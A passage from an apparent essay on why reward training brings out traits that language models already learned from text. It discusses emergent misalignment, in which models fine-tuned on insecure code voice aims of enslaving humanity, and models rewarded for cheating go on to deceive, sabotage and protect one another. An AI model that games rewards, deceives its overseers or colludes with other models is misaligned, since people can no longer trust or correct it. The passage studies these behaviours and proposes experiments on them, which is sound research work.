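Language models also acquire concepts and rewards in a different order from children. A child finds smiles rewarding long before it has any idea of a friend, while a language model already has the concepts of a friend and a traitor when it receives its first reward. Engineers therefore largely avoid the genome's problem of attaching a reward to something that doesn't exist yet, but they lose some control, because a reward may attach to a concept they weren't thinking of.

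If training selects a trait, something corresponding to it should be present beforehand. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder supports this, since its features were learned from the model's activity on pretraining text, and one of them was the toxic persona. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained before they fine-tuned it on insecure code, so later training by a company evidently isn't necessary. That model's answers were harder to judge, though, because it tended to answer everything with code. Even Li and colleagues' evidence supports the idea, since they could predict which prompts would draw harmful answers from measurements of the original model, taken before any harmful training.

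Selection should also need little information. Picking one feature out of 2.1 million takes about 21 bits, because 2²¹ is roughly 2.1 million. Fully describing how a villain talks about dinner guests, money and world government would take far more. When rewarding bad car advice produces such a character, most of that description must come from somewhere other than the reward. This argument is rough, because thousands of rewarded answers could carry more than 21 bits and a persona may involve many features at once.

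If training selects an existing trait rather than building a new one, other traits associated with it should come too. Evolved robots acquired only traits that helped them feed or did no harm. But the models trained on insecure code acquired opinions about enslaving humanity, which did nothing to improve their code, and models trained on obviously bad advice became sarcastic. This is hard to explain if training built the trait piece by piece, but easy if the pieces already occurred together in the text.

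Finally, if the earlier text changes, the same reward should bring out different traits. Jose and Stastny tested this with another set of invented documents, which linked cheating to ethical views that are not naturally connected with it. Models trained on these documents adopted those views when they later learned to cheat, although the reward had nothing to do with ethics. Together with the failed attempt to give permission in advance, this suggests that new associations are easier to add than old ones are to remove.

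A more decisive experiment would start before pretraining. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text without accounts of cheating, treachery or villainy, then reward both for cheating in the same tasks. If only the first then deceived and sabotaged, the reward would have brought out behaviour learned from the text. If both did, either the reward produced the behaviour without such accounts or the filter missed some of them. That is a serious risk, because betrayal appears throughout history, news, law and most novels. A model that had seen none of it might also understand people too poorly for a fair comparison. The same experiment with accounts of loyalty removed could test whether the models protect one another because they are imitating those accounts.

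Nearly all the evidence for selection comes from short training runs. Wang and colleagues note that their fine-tuning was brief and probably changed the model's internal features little, while companies may train their models for much longer and on many more tasks. With enough reward-based training, a model might develop tendencies that no writer has ever described, much as the robots did over 500 generations. Researchers could test this by repeating Wang and colleagues' search during a long training run and checking whether the features that drive the model's behaviour still match anything in human text.
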